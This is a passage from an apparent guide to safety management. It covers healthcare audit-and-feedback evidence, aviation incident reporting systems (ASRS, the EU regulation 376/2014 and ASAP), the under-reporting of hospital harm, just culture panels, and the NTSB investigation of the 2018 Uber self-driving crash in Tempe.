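Healthcare has far more experimental evidence on audits than aviation does, but it covers a narrower activity called "audit and feedback", in which someone measures how clinicians work, compares it with a standard and shows them the result. The latest edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most measured doctors' work, usually prescribing or ordering tests.

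The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and in about a quarter of the results practice did not improve. The average, weighted towards larger trials, was 6.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been following a guideline for 60 in every 100 patients, they would then follow it for about 63 going by the median, or 66 going by the average. Cochrane rates the certainty of the average as moderate. It judged 39 per cent of the trials to be at high risk of bias, and many trials combined the feedback with teaching or reminders.

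Effects were larger where performance was initially poor. They also tended to be larger when clinicians saw their own results instead of their team's, were compared with top performers, heard the findings from a local colleague they knew, or received a specific plan for improvement. Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers had no significant effect. Effects were smaller in trials that gave feedback repeatedly, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these patterns come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so they are only suggestions for designing an audit.

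The trials measured what clinicians did, often in routine decisions made many times a week. A safety auditor may be looking for something that happens once in several years, such as a pump that keeps running after a nurse cancels it, and may have no percentage to report. For the invented hospital, the results apply best to overridden warnings. They suggest giving each nurse her own figures alongside those of the best performers, through a colleague she trusts, with advice on what to change. But on the intensive care ward, the dose limit itself was wrong, and better feedback to nurses would not have corrected it.

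## Setting up a reporting system: what aviation does

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976.

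Auditors visit every few months or years, but pilots who nearly hit a mountain may know about it the same day. A reporting system has to get that knowledge to people who can use it, and its designers have to make several choices about how to do that.

### What people must report, and what they may

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and anyone may report anything that looks unsafe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) instead requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and airport staff to report events that may pose a significant risk, from near collisions to structural defects. The law calls these events "occurrences", a term that includes accidents. Staff must report an occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities.

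A legal duty makes reporting depend less on goodwill, at least for events that other people saw or equipment recorded. But lawmakers can list only the kinds of event they have thought of, and the duty is hard to enforce when the person who must report is the only witness. The regulation therefore also requires employers to run a voluntary system for events missing from the list and for hazards that have not yet caused an event.

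### Who receives the reports

The FAA started its reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA, which has no role in punishing violations, to receive and analyse the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the system. The drawback is that NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, whereas the FAA, as the regulator, can make every airline change. An employer that receives reports can correct a bad local procedure within days, but it can also discipline the person who reported it.

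The European rules allow more choice over who handles reports. Each employer must appoint people to handle them independently, and each country may give responsibility for the national system to its aviation regulator, its accident investigators or another independent body.

### Names and penalties

Anonymity gives the reporter the most protection, but nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the reporter's name and keeps it from others. ASRS is confidential while analysts work on a report, and then they remove the name for good.

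Pilots also want to know whether a report could cost them their licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not use ASRS reports for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller. It can then record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

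- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The word "inadvertent" can be misleading. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the American law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) upheld a finding that someone's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

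This waiver covers only the FAA's penalties. The European regulation also bars employers from penalising staff over what they report, unless there was wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law can still override the regulation's protection against prosecution.

### The form

Leveson warns that people will avoid a form that interrupts their normal work or asks for irrelevant details. She says staff on one large air traffic control system could file an official report by copying the safety engineers into the email they were already sending to whoever could fix the problem.

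Free text suits events that nobody expected, but it makes reports hard to compare. Leveson notes that ASRS reporters use inconsistent terms and sometimes misjudge causes. New categories added for digital cockpits also make it hard to compare newer reports with older ones. The European regulation requires a minimum set of facts, a standard database format and a common risk scale, so that countries can pool their reports.

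### A report's path through ASRS

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who was taking off from a small airfield with no control tower. As the aircraft neared flying speed, the pilot saw a white pickup truck on the runway. It was too late to stop, so the pilot lifted off without knowing how much clearance there was. An airport employee had let someone drive onto the runway to look for a hubcap. Snow lay on both sides and the runway markings were freshly painted, so the white truck was very hard to see.

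NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles such a report. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so those reports are not confidential. The pickup was a near miss, so this exception would not apply.

The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and decide which records need full analysis. NASA keeps only a broad category for the rest. An analyst may phone the reporter, in this case perhaps to ask what rules the airfield had for vehicles. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter, who needs it as proof for the FAA's waiver. It destroys the original report and puts a version without names in a public database.

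After that, NASA can no longer ask the reporter questions or tell them what came of the report. Leveson wants reporters to be thanked when their report arrives and later told what was done. ASRS returns the strip and publishes a monthly newsletter. The European regulation comes closer to what she wants, because it requires employers to tell staff regularly what they did about reported problems.

If a report describes a hazard that someone should deal with, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever has the authority to act. In 2023, an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles led the airport to promise a larger painted "X", closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. Another alert led an FAA office to find that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and to arrange a correction.

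NASA does not verify the reports, and a reporter who describes a problem well may still propose a poor solution. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces an ASRS report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up because a noise-cancelling headset had masked the warning horn. Three people tested the headsets on the ground and confirmed that they masked the horn. The pilot recommended uncovering one ear for landing, but a contributor to the equivalent British system said this was a significant risk because crews then struggled to hear each other. The important finding for the hazard analysis is that pilots may not hear the horn, which calls for a change to the headset or the warning.

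ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA wrote in April 2026 that monthly intake "generally exceeds 10,000", but its tables show 8,846 for February 2026 and 9,881 for April. NASA issued 52 alerts in April, about one for every 190 reports. An older estimate, quoted in *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, put the cost of ASRS at about $3 million a year for 30,000 reports, or $100 each.

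### A committee that can act

The FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) keeps reports closer to the people who can fix the problem. Airlines, repair stations and other companies set up their own programmes, and employees report to a committee made up of a manager, a representative of the employees or their union, and an FAA inspector. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says that the committee should reach a consensus on each report, meaning that each member finds the decision acceptable, even if not everyone thinks it is the best one. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the inspector decides whether to accept the report.

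If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no enforcement action against the employee, and according to Leveson, the company may not use the report to discipline the employee either. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. It can also require retraining, and an employee who does not complete the retraining loses the protection.

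Unlike NASA, the committee can question people inside the company and follow up its own recommendations. It should check every year whether past corrections worked and whether later changes to manuals, checklists or training have undone them. But the company may decline a recommendation about its own procedures if the programme's manager records why. Employees also have to trust a committee that includes their employer and their regulator, whereas ASRS keeps both at a distance. Companies can send copies of their reports to ASRS so that a lesson does not stay inside one airline, as it did before the Dulles crash.

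The European regulation puts more pressure on companies to act. When a company finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis and planned action within 30 days, and normally its final results within three months. The company must also monitor whether the action works, and the authority must intervene if the response is inadequate.

### Recording what nobody reports

Flight-data monitoring can catch errors that pilots never noticed. Airlines collect the data their aircraft record on every flight and search it for single events, such as an unusually steep descent, and for patterns across many flights. The American programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance, is voluntary, but some other countries require monitoring. Leveson reports that the data has shown the need to change operating procedures for particular fleets and air traffic control practices at certain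 airports.

Airlines remove the crew's identity early in the process, but for a limited time a "gatekeeper", typically a captain approved by the pilots' association, can trace the crew and ask what happened. Two more reports in NASA's June 2026 newsletter show why the crew's account matters. In one, the autopilot pushed the nose down just above the runway during an automatic landing and disconnected, and the aircraft bounced. Flight data would show most of that. In the other, a captain lost navigation guidance while descending among the mountains near Aspen and hesitated, because every procedure the captain had briefed for abandoning the approach depended on that guidance. Flight data could show the delay but not the reason for it. The pickup on the runway might leave no trace in an aircraft's data.

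EASA's guidance on the European law, *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, explains that the regulation does not cover automatic sources such as these, although other rules may. Monitoring can also change what people report. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many monitoring programmes give crews incentives to write a report when their flight may have triggered an alert.

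### What report counts cannot show

It is tempting to treat the number of reports as a measure of danger. But, leaving aside events that several people report, the number depends on three things:

**reports = events × chance of noticing × chance of reporting what was noticed**

Suppose an airline has 1,000 safety events in a year. Crews notice half of them and report a fifth of those they notice, which gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 reports. The next year there are only 800 events, and crews still notice half, but they now trust the system more and report half of what they notice. That gives 800 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 200 reports, twice as many as the year before, even though events fell by a fifth.

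The number of events also depends on how much people fly. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. NASA (2021) attributed this 39 per cent fall to the reduction in flights during the pandemic.

A real decline in reports can be just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation manages an ASAP for charter companies and other operators. AIN's *ACSF* (2025) reports that submissions fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the cause might be the season, safer flying, better training or fewer employees taking part. If the chance that an employee reported an event had dropped from 50 to 35 per cent, that alone would explain the decline. AIN thought lower participation was more likely because ASRS was still receiving many reports, but ASRS draws on a much wider group, so this is weak evidence.

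The mix of reports can also differ from the mix of events. Leveson argues that immunity skews ASRS towards rule violations, because pilots who have broken a rule gain protection by filing. In a NASA study of nine years of helicopter reports, breaches of federal regulations were by far the largest category. If crews noticed 100 rule violations and 300 confusing procedures, and reported 60 per cent of the violations but only 10 per cent of the confusing procedures, NASA would receive 60 reports of violations and 30 of confusing procedures. Violations would then make up two-thirds of the reports but only a quarter of the events. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) reports that the two largest categories in its programme in 2024, 2025 and 2026 were flying at the wrong altitude and coming close to other traffic. These may be persistent risks, or they may be the events pilots most readily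 notice and report.

Comparing organisations by their reports is also unreliable. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives figures for American railways from 1997 to 2000, when 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries were recorded among the railways' own workers, and 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. Contractors had far fewer recorded injuries for each death. They may have done more dangerous work, or they may have been more reluctant to report injuries. The European regulation states that the reports countries exchange should not serve as benchmarks of safety performance. Ranking airlines by their reports would also give them a reason to discourage reporting.

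An independent count of events can help an airline interpret the number of reports it receives. If flight data show 40 approaches in a month that were too fast or too high, and crews reported ten of them, the airline knows that crews report about a quarter of such events. It can then tell whether a later rise in reports reflects more bad approaches or more willingness to report them. Airlines have no such check for confusing charts or trucks on runways.

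Despite these weaknesses, most people agree that ASRS has been very successful, according to Leveson, who cites improved traffic control procedures and unsafe airport conditions that were quickly corrected. A biased collection of reports can still reveal hazards, because one credible report may be enough. Los Angeles airport, for example, could repaint its markings without knowing how many pilots had misread them. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. However, NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

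## Why people do not report, and what changes that

NASA doesn't know what share of aviation's close calls are reported to its system, because nobody has an independent count of them. Hospitals can make a better estimate, because medical records often show harm that nobody reported. Researchers who compared staff reports with medical records found that staff had reported only a small part of the harm in the records.

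### How much harm hospitals miss

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made this comparison twice. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, with harm ranging from temporary to fatal. The investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14 per cent. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

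Some of these events were probably unavoidable, and hospitals answering two years later may have lost or withheld a few reports. But every hospital that replied had a reporting system, so the gap was not due to a lack of software.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found an even wider gap at three American hospitals known for their safety programmes. Reviewers searched 795 records from October 2004 for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated further wherever they found one. This method found 354 harmful events, while an automated search of discharge codes found 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. Several of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the trigger tool. The three counts add up to the study's total of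 393, so it apparently credited each event to only one method and may have undercounted voluntary reports. But the undercount would have to be very large to change the finding that few harmful events were reported voluntarily.

The inspector general's second comparison looks more encouraging. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals gave answers about 266 harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. They had captured 94 of these events (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent, compared with 86 per cent missed in the first study. The status of the other 16 per cent was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

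The newer figure also counts harm that hospitals found through "other surveillance systems", so this improvement does not show that nurses and doctors now report more. Hospitals most often detected the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 per cent), according to Fierce Healthcare.

Records can't replace reports, though. If a nurse notices she has picked up the wrong drug and puts it back, the patient's record won't show the mistake. Records also tend to leave out why something happened. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that they relied on staff reports mainly for that kind of detail, although they knew the reports were incomplete.

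### Harm that staff do not recognise

A report depends on somebody recognising an event and then deciding to report it. The 2012 figures allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed to the gap. Administrators judged that staff had not seen 62 per cent of all the events as something to report. Another 25 per cent were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported those as well, the capture rate would have risen from 14 to 38 per cent. Staff therefore recognised about 38 per cent of events as reportable, and reported about 37 per cent of those:

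**0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14**

On these figures, a hospital could give its staff a perfect reporting form and complete protection from punishment and still miss more than 60 per cent of the harm. But the figures rest on administrators' opinions of what staff had been thinking two years earlier. Someone afraid to report might also have said that the event didn't seem reportable.

Administrators often explained unreported events by saying that nobody had made an obvious error, or that the harm was a known side effect or a common occurrence. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are often a focus of hospitals' safety work. They reported only one of 17 events linked to catheters, a common source of infection. In the later study, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not regard 46 per cent of the missed events as harm and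 could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's illness.

HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. They asked staff to report all harm, so each nurse had to decide what counted as harm. OIG recommended a national list as a teaching aid. Such a list would also need an open category for events its writers did not foresee. Thirteen years later, OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals were still applying narrow definitions of harm, and OIG asked two federal agencies to agree on common ones. OIG's website still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

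Making reports compulsory does not ensure that staff recognize reportable events either. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside bodies, but HHS OIG found that they had reported only five. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few to give a reliable reporting rate, but the unreported ones included two that contributed to patients' deaths.

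### Forms, silence and fear

People sometimes recognise a problem but don't report it through the official channel. Accident investigators often discover this and recommend reminding staff of the rules or retraining them. Leveson says this works for a short time before people return to their old habits, because the system around them causes the behaviour. She identifies three reasons people don't report: the form is awkward, nobody replies, or they fear the consequences.

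**Awkward forms.** A nurse who has to leave a patient and log into a separate website may never finish the report. Letting staff copy safety engineers into an email, as the air traffic control project did, avoids that problem. In the invented hospital, the pump could have a button that sends its log and a short message from the nurse to a pharmacist. A message such as "This patient was given another patient's drug" is enough to start an inquiry, and the investigator can collect the details more reliably than a nurse at the end of a shift. Easier reporting will bring in more trivial reports, so the hospital also has to pay someone to sort them.

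People stop reporting when their reports seem to get no response. Leveson recommends thanking reporters, telling them what was done, and admitting it when a reasonable time has passed without a solution. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry had studied important safety problems without resolving them. Engineers had warned that operators had been taught to do the wrong thing in some circumstances, but nobody changed operating practice. The regulator was stricter in 1996, when it ordered the Millstone plant in Connecticut to stay closed until managers, who had let known problems continue, could demonstrate a "safety conscious work environment".

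Hospital staff have some reason to think that reports change little. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events, and five led to a change of policy. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the later study, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Many reports don't justify a new policy, but a nurse who hears nothing can't tell whether the hospital considered her report and decided against a change, or never read it.

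People may not report because they fear discipline, or simply because they don't want to fill out more paperwork. Leveson recommends a written policy that sets out reporters' rights and how the organisation will use what they say, with anonymity where reporting could harm them. She warns that trust is harder to regain than to win in the first place. A pilot can get protection from penalties by reporting to NASA, an outside body, but a nurse's report often goes to her own manager, who may have caused the problem or may want to keep bad news from senior staff. If reports went instead to an independent safety team that answers to the hospital's board, the manager could still learn of the event in order to fix it, but would not decide whether anyone else heard about it.

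### Why a good ward may report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then part of a Harvard team studying medication errors, compared eight hospital units. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises her 1996 paper, the detected error rate was higher where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly. She had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships. She concluded that the detected rate depended on willingness to report as well as on the number of errors, and that willingness might matter more where errors had serious consequences.

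Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers differed widely even within one hospital. Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson attributed the difference to small groups and the doctors and nurse managers who led them, so a hospital-wide policy may have little effect on a ward whose manager humiliates people.

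Eight units are a small sample, and the better-led ones may have differed in other ways, such as how many drugs they gave. Still, the result suggests that league tables of reported errors would mislead hospitals as much as they would airlines, because a ward manager could improve the ward's rank fastest by making staff afraid to report.

Rewarding wards for filing many reports would be a mistake too. Ten reports of the same pump fault in a year suggest that staff are willing to report, but also that nobody has fixed the fault. A hospital can learn more by comparing each ward's reports with a sample of the ward's medical records and by checking what managers did about repeated problems.

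### Just culture as a procedure

A promise not to punish honest mistakes means little until staff know who decides which mistakes were honest. A just culture policy therefore needs to name the judges, state the test they apply and provide an appeal. The committees that review ASAP reports at US airlines are one model. The invented hospital could form a similar panel from a nurse chosen by her colleagues, a doctor from another ward and a member of the safety team, none of whom manages the person under review.

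The panel could ask the same questions in every case:

1. Did the person intend harm, or falsify a record to hide what had happened?
2. Did the person knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason connected with the patient's care?
3. Might a colleague with similar training have done the same in those circumstances?

The panel should give the same answer whether the patient recovered or died, because otherwise it would punish bad luck. It should also judge the person only by what they knew at the time.

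Under this test, the panel should not discipline the two intensive care nurses who typed tenfold doses in the invented hospital. Nothing suggests that they intended harm or knew of the risk, and the pump logs support their account that they mistook the warning for the usual false alarm.

A different nurse might silence a patient's alarms to sleep, knowing nobody else was watching. She would fail the second question, and both colleagues and patients would stop trusting a policy that protected her.

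The third question can also lead the panel to excuse too much. If unsafe shortcuts have become normal on a ward, almost anyone there might have done the same. That is a good reason not to single out one nurse, but the panel must then report the shortcut to the people responsible for the hazard analysis.

People who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal before any penalty takes effect. The person accused needs written reasons and access to the evidence, including pump logs and staffing records. The hospital could also publish short, anonymous accounts of past decisions, so staff can see how the panel applies the test before they need to rely on it.

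### Who draws the line

Many advocates of just culture would reserve punishment for recklessness, meaning that someone knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. This protects people who make ordinary errors and still lets an organisation remove someone who endangers patients. Staff can also know the rule in advance.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whom Leveson cites on this subject, asks who draws that line. The test has a weakness here, because recklessness depends on what someone knew, and other people judge that after they have seen the outcome. A manager who left a ward short of staff may find it convenient to call a nurse's shortcut reckless. Who judges can therefore matter more than how the policy is worded.

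Yet if a hospital refuses to define the line between acceptable and punishable conduct, staff can still be punished, and whoever is in charge at the time decides. A mixed panel and a real right of appeal make those decisions easier to challenge, but they bind only the hospital. Prosecutors and licensing boards apply their own tests, so a nurse could satisfy the hospital's panel and still face charges. A hospital that is honest with its staff would tell them this before they report.

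Neither position gives much attention to the injured patient, who may feel that "just culture" lets professionals excuse one another. The Health Foundation's *Reporting and investigations*, by a writer who has worked with harmed patients, says that most of them want above all to stop the same thing happening again, and that the wish for blame often comes after an organisation has failed to be honest or to investigate properly. This is one person's experience, and some families will want punishment however honest the hospital is. But TechTarget reports that, in the 2025 study, hospitals told patients about only around a third of the harm events.

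A hospital can tell a patient what happened in their care without revealing who filed a confidential report. It can also explain what it will change and name the manager responsible for the change. The patient could then hold that manager accountable for fixing the problem, even when no individual deserves punishment for the error.

### Collecting reports without investigating them

Healthcare took incident reporting from aviation but copied the collection of reports much more fully than the work that follows a report. Airlines built their reporting systems on decades of formal accident investigation. Hospitals had no comparable history, and many put their effort into databases, longer forms and more elaborate categories. *Incident reporting and patient safety* adds that aviation used reports to supplement the comprehensive accident databases it already had. Healthcare tried to use reports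 as a substitute for such data, although they are poor evidence of how often harm occurs.

Errors and gaps in a report matter less if its main purpose is to start an inquiry. One nurse's incomplete or even mistaken account can lead an investigator to a real hazard, while collecting more reports of the same kind adds little. Falls made up about a fifth of the incidents in England's national reporting system in the mid-2010s. Hospitals could have counted most ordinary falls in some other way, leaving more time for unusual events, where a single report may be the only sign of a new danger.

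The American figures support only part of this criticism. Hospitals in the 2012 study investigated most of the events their staff reported, so a lack of investigations cannot alone explain why only five led to a policy change. The hospitals may have investigated poorly, lacked the authority to make changes, or found nothing that needed changing. HHS OIG also found that information about a quarter of the events never reached the people responsible for monitoring safety and changing policy.

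Some causes are also beyond any one hospital's control, such as a confusing drug label or a badly designed pump. According to The Health Foundation, patient safety researchers Charles Vincent and Carl Macrae supported creating a medical accident investigation branch for England's National Health Service. A parliamentary committee recommended an independent national investigator, and by September 2015 the government had accepted the proposal.

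## Investigating an accident or incident

*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) dates the first independent investigation of an air crash to 1912 and the creation of Britain's investigation body to 1915. Investigators have to establish what happened, explain it and recommend changes. Their hardest decision is how far from the event to look for an explanation.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows what depends on that decision. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber's software was driving. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National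 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

### Choosing what to investigate

According to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), police calculated that Herzberg would have been safe if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet. The event would then have been a near miss, and perhaps nobody outside Uber would have investigated it, even though the software, the operator and the company would have been the same.

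The severity of an event's outcome is therefore a poor guide to how much an organisation can learn from it. Deaths always need investigating, because families are owed an explanation. Among other events, an organisation learns most from those that could easily have killed someone, that it had ruled out in its hazard analysis, or that happened again after a supposed fix. So in the invented hospital, a single report of a pump that did not respond to a cancel command is enough to start an investigation, even if the patient is unharmed.

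### Who investigates

An investigator who works for the company involved, or for the regulator that approved its work, may have to criticise their own employer. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, is meant to prevent this. It requires the investigating authority to be independent and makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation, excluding blame and liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative, with advisers from the airline or manufacturer.

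The NTSB works in a similar way in aviation and on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can compel people to testify and hand over documents, but it cannot make rules. When it sent its Tempe recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, the NTSB (2019) wrote that it "would appreciate" a response within 90 days. Being separate from regulators also leaves the NTSB free to criticise them, and it called NHTSA's process for assessing test cars inadequate.

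The NTSB does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide information. Prosecutors can still bring charges, as they did against the Tempe operator in 2020, according to a news report that Macrae cites.

Under the NTSB's party system, organisations with relevant technical knowledge join the fact-finding. In the Tempe investigation, the parties were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Uber replayed the car's sensor data for the investigators. Volvo simulated how the car would have responded with Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

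Outsiders would have struggled to do this work, but the parties in Tempe also had interests to protect, and none of them represented Herzberg. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its result suited Volvo. The NTSB compared it with physical tests by two outside organisations, which also found that the braking could avoid a pedestrian or greatly reduce the speed of impact. The parties contribute facts, but only the NTSB decides on the findings.

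### Preserving evidence

Investigators have to secure evidence before someone repairs, overwrites or removes it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the city removed a decorative brick path on the central reservation that looked like a walkway and replaced it with rocks. The Volvo's own control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but the operator's supervisor, who reached the scene almost at once, never asked her to take one, so the NTSB had to rely on a police specialist's view that she showed no signs of impairment.

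Investigators also need several kinds of evidence, because any one kind can mislead. The operator said her own phone had been in her purse and she had been attending to the car's tablet computer. But the tablet's data showed that she had not been using it, and streaming companies' records showed that her account had been playing a television show for the whole trip.

The dashboard video was misleading too. In it, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that almost no driver could have stopped. Four days after the crash, police returned at the same hour with an officer in similar dark clothing standing in for her. The officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 637 feet away, which shows that the camera made the road look darker than it was. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a driver at 44 mph might not have noticed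 her from that far away.

### Establishing the sequence

The investigators then put the data from the software, the cameras and the tablet on one clock.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
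| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The sequence reveals two design problems that investigators could not have found by examining the wrecked car. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that might be standing still, even though she was steadily crossing the road. The software was also not designed to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

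In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second and did not warn the operator during that time. If the limited braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the car would not brake hard even to soften it. Uber was relying on the operator to intervene. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

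### Explaining why people did what they did

Once investigators know how an event ended, the decisions that led to it look obviously wrong. This is **hindsight bias**, and phrases such as "she should have" are a common sign of it. "She should have watched the road" is true, but it does not explain why she didn't or show whether the next operator will. Leveson recommends asking why each action made sense to the person at the time, given what they knew, their goals and the pressures they were under.

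The operator had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. People are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and the better it works, the less they watch. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and had already identified overreliance on automation in its investigation of a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. Complacency does not excuse the operator, who knew that Uber banned phones. A just culture panel might well decide that she had knowingly taken a serious risk, but that is a separate question from how Uber could keep its other 253 operators in Tempe alert.

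Investigators should ask the same question about engineers and managers. Uber suppressed braking because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. In 25 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another driver had rear-ended the test car, which may have made needless braking seem the more pressing danger. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its own radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

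To guard against hindsight bias, investigators can consider only what people could have known beforehand. After the Uber crash, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that it was predictable except for its exact time and place. Uber's records from before the crash support his claim. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

### Root cause analysis and its critics

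Root cause analysis usually works backwards from an event. In its simplest form, the investigator keeps asking "why?" until reaching a cause whose removal would have prevented the event. For Tempe, it might go like this:

- Why did the car hit Herzberg? It did not brake.
- Why not? The software left emergencies of this kind to the operator.
- Why did the operator not brake? She was looking at her phone.

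The method doesn't require the investigator to stop at the third answer, and many guides to root cause analysis include organisational causes too. But stopping there is tempting because the answer is true, names someone and suggests an obvious remedy. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, calls this temptation "root cause seduction". According to the slides, believing in a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They concentrate on operators and broken parts, ignore management, and end up fixing symptoms while the same accident keeps happening.

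The choice of a root cause can also protect whoever commissioned the investigation. If Uber had investigated alone and stopped at the operator's phone use, no manager would have had to explain why only one person was in the car. Investigators also can't determine from the evidence alone which cause is the root, because Herzberg might have survived if any one of several things had been different, including the operator's attention, the delay in braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's system.

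### How CAST works

In CAST, Leveson's alternative, the analyst asks why the controls meant to prevent this kind of loss did not prevent it. The analysis has five stages.

1. **Gather the basic information.** The analyst defines the system, the hazard and the constraints, lists the events, and examines the physical equipment. In Tempe, the hazard was a test car heading for a person without slowing down enough.

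2. **Draw the safety control structure.** Here it runs from the brakes and software to the operator, her supervisors, Uber's managers, the state of Arizona and NHTSA.

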